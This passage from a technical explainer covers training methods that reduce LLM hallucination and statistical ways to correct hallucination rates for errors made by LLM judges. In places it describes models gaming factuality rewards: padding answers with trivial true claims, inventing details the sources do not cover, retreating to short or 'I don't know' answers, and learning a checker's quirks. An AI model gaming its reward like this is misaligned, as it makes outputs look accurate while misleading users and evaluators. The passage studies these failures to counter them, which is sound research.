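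The published gain has not been confirmed either. Chen and colleagues did not have people check the results because they considered it too expensive. Even the baseline score changed when Amatya and colleagues repeated the tests. Before the additional training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 35.8% on biographies in their tests and 25.9% in the original ones, although both teams used VeriScore.

It is therefore unclear whether full training makes a model's relevant claims more accurate, or whether part of the 23-point gain comes from safer, less informative claims. To find out, researchers would have to run the full training and have human raters check claims from before and after it for accuracy and relevance, without knowing which model wrote them.

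### Rewarding only responses without errors

Other teams have changed the training signal so that it rewards filler less. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) replaced the percentage with a reward of 1 or 0. A program retrieves passages from web pages collected in advance, and a language model compares the whole response with them. The response gets 0 if anything in it contradicts the passages and 1 otherwise.

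The Tarrow response gets 0 because its date is wrong, and adding trivial facts can't raise its score. Each additional claim can only increase the risk of a 0. But if the date were correct, the response would get 1, because the source neither confirms nor contradicts the claim about trains. A model can therefore invent details without penalty when the retrieved pages don't cover them.

"I don't know" also scores 1, so a model could get the maximum score by never answering. To prevent this, training subtracts a penalty that grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those of the starting model. In one experiment with a weak penalty, the model learned to give very short, uninformative responses, and tripling the penalty stopped this.

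The results for Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, compare the binary reward with one based on VeriScore. AlpacaEval measures how often an LLM judge prefers the model's responses to those of a fixed competitor.

| | Starting model | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims in long responses | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong short answers | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |

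In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of supported claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model had mostly dropped wrong claims. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it declined to answer 55% of the questions. When the researchers told it to answer every question, its accuracy was the same as before training, so it had not forgotten the answers.

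Two details make the comparison less decisive. Chen, Asai and colleagues describe the VeriScore reward without the relevance term, and leaving out that term had also lowered the win rate in the earlier study. They also stopped training if the model lost more than 10% on any test of general skills, and used those same tests to show that its skills were intact.

### A penalty for good answers only

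*Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical model trained with two scores. A task score between 0 and 1 measures how well a response meets a list of clinical criteria, and a second score is based on a fact-checker that looks for unsupported claims. Simply subtracting the share of unsupported claims from the task score let the model reduce the penalty by adding true statements of little value, or avoid it by saying less.

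Against dilution, a program groups claims with similar meanings and keeps one from each group. It then gives each remaining claim a weight w, which is its highest similarity to any sentence in the response. The penalty is the weighted share of claims that the checker marked as refuted or uncertain:

penalty = (sum of w over refuted and uncertain claims) / (sum of w over all claims).

This stops a model from raising its score by repeating a fact in different words. It may not stop other filler, because a trivial fact that has a sentence to itself matches that sentence almost perfectly and so gets nearly the maximum weight.

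Against excessive caution, the penalty applies fully only to responses that already do the task well:

reward = task score − g × penalty, with g = σ(10 × (task score − 0.85) / 0.2).

The factor g is about 0.01 at a task score of 0.75, 0.5 at 0.85 and 0.99 at 0.95. A weak response can therefore improve without losing points for its errors.

When a response contains many errors, the formula can give a lower reward for a better answer. If half of the weighted claims are unsupported, the reward is 0.75 at a task score of 0.75 but 0.45 at 0.95. At this model's error rates, about 8% before fact-based training, the effect almost disappears.

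With the gated penalty, refuted claims fell from 4.7% to 2.5% and uncertain ones from 3.6% to 2.1%. The score on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, fell only from 66.2 to 65.1. In a separate comparison, a fixed penalty reduced hallucination about as much but severely lowered the task score.

The program reused earlier verdicts for claims with similar meanings, which cut searches by about 85% but introduced a new source of error. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the program can treat two claims as equivalent when they differ slightly in a drug dose.

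### Training a model to leave out doubtful claims

Calibration-aware generation, the method in *Only Say What You Know*, uses fact-checking to write training examples instead of rewards. It applies to models that reason in writing before they answer:

1. VeriScore checks the claims in each step of the model's reasoning.
2. A program labels the step reliable if the share of supported claims is above a threshold, for which values of 0.4 to 0.5 worked best.
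3. GPT-5 rewrites the final answer, removing or softening anything that depends on unreliable steps.
4. The model trains on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer.

The trained model then labels each step of its reasoning as it generates it. A step might still give 1913 as the bridge's opening date, but if the model labels that step unreliable, the date should not appear in the answer.

For Qwen3-8B, precision rose from 60.2% to 70.8%. Recall, the number of supported claims relative to K, fell from 79.4% to 73.1%. Another round of training, in which the model learned from a larger one, raised recall to 76.8% but lowered precision to 69.7%. Final answers became about 63% shorter. The drop in recall understates the loss of supported claims because recall is capped at 100%. A response with twice as many supported claims as K could lose half of them and still have a recall of 100%.

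The same paper tested the VeriScore and binary rewards as competitors and found much smaller gains than their developers had. Neither changed a model's average precision by more than 2.5 points. With the VeriScore reward, Llama-3.1-8B's precision went from 62.9% to 63.0%, although its recall rose from 67.7% to 80.6%. The prompts and the models that ran VeriScore differed from those in the original study, and researchers may tune a competing method less carefully than their own. Still, a second team did not obtain the large gain in precision.

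### Were the final tests independent of the training?

A model can learn the quirks of the checker that trains it, so a final test with the same checker may overstate the improvement. The four methods differ in how far they avoid this:

| Method | Checker in training | Checker in the final test of long responses |
|---|---|---|
| Three-part reward | VeriScore with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model | VeriScore with its original, smaller models |
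| Binary reward | Qwen3-32B, looking for contradictions in the whole response | GPT-4.1 models, checking each claim for support |
| Gated penalty | Small claim extractor and search, with stored verdicts | The same pipeline with GPT-5 as extractor and new searches |
| Calibration-aware generation | VeriScore, with GPT-5 rewriting the answers | VeriScore with GPT-5 |

Changing the language model inside VeriScore removes the quirks of one model but keeps the definition of a good response, so a filler claim about immigration law counts as supported with either model. The binary reward had the most independent test of the four because the test used different models and asked them a different question, but that test also counts true filler as correct.

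Its strongest evidence comes from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A program compares the model's choice with the answer key, so neither an LLM judge nor a search engine can affect the result. Wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3% of all questions. That is a drop of 21.7 percentage points, or 43%, although the paper's abstract calls it 21.7% fewer wrong answers. Most of the drop came from abstention. The trained model declined to answer 27.5% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 49.4% to 60.9%.

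## How can a hallucination rate be corrected for the metric's errors?

A metric's false alarms and misses distort the hallucination rate it produces, even if the metric played no part in the model's training. If people label a sample of the outputs, an evaluator can estimate how often each type of error happens and correct the overall rate, though not the individual verdicts.

### Correcting with two error rates

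Let θ be the true share of outputs that contain a hallucination. The true positive rate (TPR) is another name for the metric's recall, and FPR is its false positive rate. Flags come from both hallucinated and sound outputs:

observed rate = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose an LLM judge flags 20% of a model's outputs, with a TPR of 0.92 and an FPR of 0.08. The corrected rate is (0.20 − 0.08) / (0.92 − 0.08) = 14.3%. Out of 1,000 outputs, about 143 contain a hallucination. The judge catches 131 of them and wrongly flags 69 of the 857 sound ones, for a total of 200 flags.

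Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

When hallucinations are rare, the corrected rate depends mostly on the FPR. If the FPR in the example were 0.10 instead of 0.08, the corrected rate would fall from 14.3% to 12.2%. Lowering the TPR by the same amount, to 0.90, would only raise the rate from 14.3% to 14.6%. The formula gives a negative rate when the judge flags a smaller share of outputs than its estimated FPR.

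### How unequal errors create a false ranking

Suppose that two models each hallucinate in 10% of their outputs and that the judge catches 92% of the hallucinations from both. It wrongly flags 5% of the first model's sound outputs but 12% of the second's, perhaps because the second paraphrases more. The observed rates are

- first model: 0.92 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 13.7%
- second model: 0.92 × 0.10 + 0.12 × 0.90 = 20.0%.

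Judging more outputs would only make this false difference look more certain. Each model needs to be corrected with its own error rates, because using the average FPR of 0.085 for both would change the rates to 6.2% and 13.8% and widen the gap from 6.3 to 7.5 points.

A judge that often agrees with people can still produce such a false ranking. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with 90% agreement can misstate a model's rate by up to 10 points in either direction. So without further assumptions, its ranking of two models is certain to be right only if their true rates differ by more than 20 points.

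Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons with no real difference. In one case, a biased judge had a kappa of 0.81 with human labels, which many researchers would call almost perfect agreement. Standard significance tests on its raw verdicts still reported a difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

### Prediction-powered inference

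The error-rate formula needs a TPR and an FPR, which usually come from a labelled sample. If that sample is drawn at random from the outputs under test, it also gives a direct estimate of the hallucination rate, which prediction-powered inference uses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed this method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for scientists who have a few trusted measurements and many predictions from a machine-learning model. For a hallucination rate, the trusted measurements are human labels and the predictions are the judge's verdicts.

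Suppose the judge flags 20% of 10,000 outputs. People label another 300 outputs from the same model, drawn at random from the same kind of requests, and the judge checks those too:

| | People: hallucinated | People: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: hallucinated | 39 | 24 | 63 |
| Judge: sound | 6 | 231 | 237 |
| Total | 45 | 255 | 300 |

On these 300 outputs, the judge's rate is 21% and the human rate is 15%, so the judge's rate is 6 points too high. Subtracting those 6 points from its 20% rate on the 10,000 gives a corrected rate of 14%.

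The margin of error has to cover chance variation in both samples. With n labelled outputs and N others, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(V/n + W/N),

where V is the variance of the judge's error and W is the variance of its verdicts. The error is +1 for the 8% of labelled outputs that the judge wrongly flags, −1 for the 2% that it misses and 0 for the rest. V is therefore 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964, W is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, and the margin is 3.6 points. The 300 human labels alone would give 15% with a margin of 4.0 points, so 10,000 extra verdicts have narrowed it by only 0.4 points.

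*PPI++* (2023) improves on this by choosing how much weight to give the judge. The estimate becomes

human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other outputs − judge's rate on the sample).

The weight λ is the value that makes the margin smallest. If λ is 0, the formula does not use the judge's labels, and if λ is 1, it is ordinary prediction-powered inference. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the error-rate correction is the same formula with λ equal to 1 / (TPR − FPR), which is at least 1 for any judge that does better than chance.

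The table gives the results for the invented sample, where the TPR is 39/45 and the FPR is 24/255. The last column shows how many human labels would give the same margin without a judge.

| Method | λ | Estimate | 95% margin | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 15.0% | 4.0 points | 300 |
| PPI++ | 0.58 | 14.4% | 3.0 points | 540 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 14.0% | 3.6 points | 380 |
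| Error-rate correction | 1.29 | 13.7% | 4.5 points | 240 |

The raw rate of 20% would have a margin of only 0.8 points, but that margin ignores the judge's mistakes.

The error-rate correction does worse here than throwing the judge's verdicts away. Its margin comes from Lee and colleagues' variance formula, which combines uncertainty about the observed rate, the TPR and the FPR:

variance = [p(1 − p)/N + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀] / (TPR − FPR)².

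In this formula, p is the observed rate, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of hallucinated and sound outputs in the labelled sample. About 80% of the variance in the example comes from uncertainty about the FPR. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference always has smaller variance than the error-rate correction.

Prediction-powered inference also works for scores that aren't yes or no, such as the factual precision of a response. If an atomic-fact checker gives 300 responses an average of 0.79 and people give them 0.85, the evaluator adds 0.06 to the checker's average on the remaining responses. The evaluator should use the whole response as the unit when calculating the margin of error, because claims in one response often share an error, and treating them as independent would make the margin too small.

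### How many labels a judge can save

The judge in this example is right about 90% of the outputs, yet with the best weighting its 10,000 verdicts are worth only about 240 extra human labels. The saving depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Arawjo gives the formula

equivalent human labels = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N)),

where N is the total number of outputs. For yes-or-no verdicts,

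ρ² = (TPR − FPR)² × θ(1 − θ) / (p(1 − p)).

In the example, ρ² is 0.46, so even with unlimited verdicts, the 300 labels would give an estimate no more precise than 300 / (1 − 0.46), or about 550, labels would give alone.

An evaluator can use the same formula to plan a study. Without a judge, people would have to label about 1,225 outputs to estimate a rate of about 15% to within 2 points. With this judge scoring 10,000 outputs, they would have to label about 700. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge with less than 0.2 not worth using. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 labels per model, which is the minimum for the method to behave properly, but with 30 labels the margin in this example would still be about 9 points.

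The same judge saves less labelling as the model improves. If the TPR and FPR stay the same but the model hallucinates in only 5% of outputs, ρ² falls to 0.25, and 300 labels combined with the judge give the same precision as about 390 labels alone. Prediction-powered inference without the tuned weight would have a margin of error of 3.4 points, compared with 2.5 for the human labels alone.

Dorner and colleagues prove a general limit on how much a judge can add to human labels. Suppose the judge agrees with people on at least half of the outputs, but its agreement rate is no higher than the share of outputs the model gets right. Then an unbiased estimate that combines the judge with a random labelled sample can be at most as precise as one from twice as many labels without the judge. For example, the limit applies to a judge that is wrong on 10% of outputs if the model is wrong on 10% or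 less. In tests on two benchmarks with leading 2024 models as judges, the gain was almost always less than twofold. The exception came when the model being evaluated was Llama-2-7B, which was much weaker than the judges.

Agreement with people is, on its own, a poor guide to how many human labels a judge saves. If a model hallucinates in 5% of its outputs and a judge flags 5% of them at random, the judge agrees with people 90.5% of the time and reports the right rate on average, but its verdicts don't reduce the number of human labels needed.

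Lee and colleagues work out when the error-rate correction does better than using the same labels for a direct human estimate. With a judge that is right on 92% of both hallucinated and sound outputs, the correction does better only if the true hallucination rate is between about 12% and 88%. With a judge below about 85% accuracy on each kind, it never does. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human preferences between pairs of responses, met the condition for the correction to do better. GPT-4.1-mini met it on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

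### When the error rates are known only within bounds

A small labelled sample can give implausible error rates by chance. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, limit the damage by allowing only values within a plausible range. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, looks for the θ, TPR and FPR that make the observed counts most probable:

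1. Each labelled output falls into one of four groups, with probabilities θ × TPR, θ × (1 − TPR), (1 − θ) × FPR and (1 − θ) × (1 − FPR).
2. Each unlabelled output is flagged with probability TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ).
3. A program multiplies the probabilities of all the outputs and finds the values that give the largest product, while keeping the TPR and FPR within their bounds.

The bounds can come from earlier knowledge of the judge, but Shen and colleagues calculate them from the labelled sample as 75% credible intervals. For the 300 outputs above, these run from about 0.79 to 0.91 for the TPR and from 0.08 to 0.12 for the FPR. The best fit without bounds is a TPR of 0.86, an FPR of 0.09 and a hallucination rate of 14.4%. This TPR and FPR are both within their bounds, so adding the bounds doesn't change the estimate. The bounds matter when the labelled and unlabelled outputs are less consistent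 with each other, which is more likely with few labels.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments and unsafe responses. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods, which is roughly the improvement that 10% more labels would give. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30%.

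Using bounds introduces some bias. If the bounds exclude the true error rates, more data won't remove the resulting bias, and a wrong bound on the false positive rate does the most harm when hallucinations are rare. The mathematical analysis covers only error rates fixed at a single value, so the evidence for bounds estimated from the data comes from experiments.

### What can invalidate a correction

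All these methods assume that the labelled outputs resemble the outputs under test. Prediction-powered inference requires the judge's average error to be the same in both sets, while the error-rate correction requires only the same TPR and FPR. The error-rate correction therefore works better when only the hallucination rate changes. Suppose an evaluator reuses the 300 labels for a new model that hallucinates in 5% of outputs, and the judge's TPR and FPR stay the same. The judge flags 13.3% of the outputs. Subtracting the old average error of 6 points gives 7.3%, while the error-rate correction gives the true 5%.

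But a judge's error rates often change with the model being judged. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. With Mistral Large as the judge, TPR − FPR was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
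| Error-rate correction, shared labels | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Error-rate correction, separate labels | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using one set of error rates for both models made an already wrong ranking much more extreme. PPI++ got the direction right but exaggerated the lead. Fiedler recommends measuring TPR − FPR for each model before sharing labels between them, though this doesn't guarantee an accurate comparison. On mathematics questions, the two models were nearly tied and the judge's quality didn't differ reliably between them, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

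*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) shows how hard this assumption is to meet in a large study. It estimated the share of hallucinated tokens in 30 languages by adjusting a detector's flags for its precision and recall. Multiplying the flagged share by precision gives the share correctly flagged, and dividing by recall adds the hallucinations missed. The study had human labels for only five languages and otherwise relied on errors that GPT-4 had inserted into its own answers.

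In the five languages, both kinds of label led to similar corrected rates, such as 9.2% and 10.2% in one case, although the detector was much less accurate when judged by the human labels. In German, its F1 was 0.895 on GPT-4's labels and 0.650 on human ones. The rates can still match because the correction uses precision divided by recall, which stays the same if both fall by the same proportion. This ratio equals the number of true hallucinations divided by the number of flags, so it also depends on how common hallucinations are in the labelled texts, where GPT-4 had added them on purpose. If they are rarer in ordinary answers, false alarms make up more of the flags and the corrected rates are probably too high.

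A new domain can change the judge's error rates as much as a new model can, so it also needs new labels. A new judge doesn't, because the evaluator can run it on the outputs that people have already labelled and recalculate the correction. But the evaluator has to notice that the judge has changed, and may not if a company updates a commercial model without changing its name.

Adjusting the judge's prompt until it agrees with the labelled sample also invalidates the correction, because the judge will then make fewer errors on that sample than on other outputs. Arawjo recommends tuning the prompt on a separate set of outputs.

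No correction can remove errors in the human labels, which earlier comparisons found to be common. If the annotators miss a fifth of the hallucinations and make no other mistakes, a human-labeled rate of 15% means a true rate of about 19%. The corrected estimate would still be close to 14%, with the same margin.

### What to disclose with a hallucination rate

Arawjo, Fiedler and Yang and colleagues each propose a checklist for results from LLM judges. Combined with the choices that change a hallucination rate, they suggest reporting:

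- the judge's exact version, prompt and settings, and how the program counted replies it could not read
- the evidence the judge used, such as a reference answer, a supplied document or web pages retrieved on a given date
- whether the rate counts claims or responses, and how many claims a response contains on average
- how many requests the model declined, and whether the denominator includes them
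- how many outputs people labelled, how they were chosen, how well the annotators agreed and how many errors of each kind the judge made
- the raw rate, the corrected rate, the correction method and the sources of uncertainty that the margin covers.

If one evaluation compares several models, the labelled sample and the judge's errors should appear separately for each. For the invented example, a full statement might read:

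> The model answered 10,300 of 10,700 questions and declined 400. An answer counts as hallucinated if the supplied document fails to support at least one of its claims. Answers contain 12 claims on average. The judge, whose version and prompt are in the appendix, flagged 20% of 10,000 answers. Two annotators labelled the other 300, chosen at random, with a kappa of 0.81 before they resolved disagreements. They found 45 hallucinated answers, of which the judge flagged 39. The judge also flagged 24 of the 255 supported answers. The corrected hallucination rate among answered questions is 14.4%, with a 95% margin of 3.0 points (PPI++). The margin covers chance variation in both samples but not errors in the human labels.
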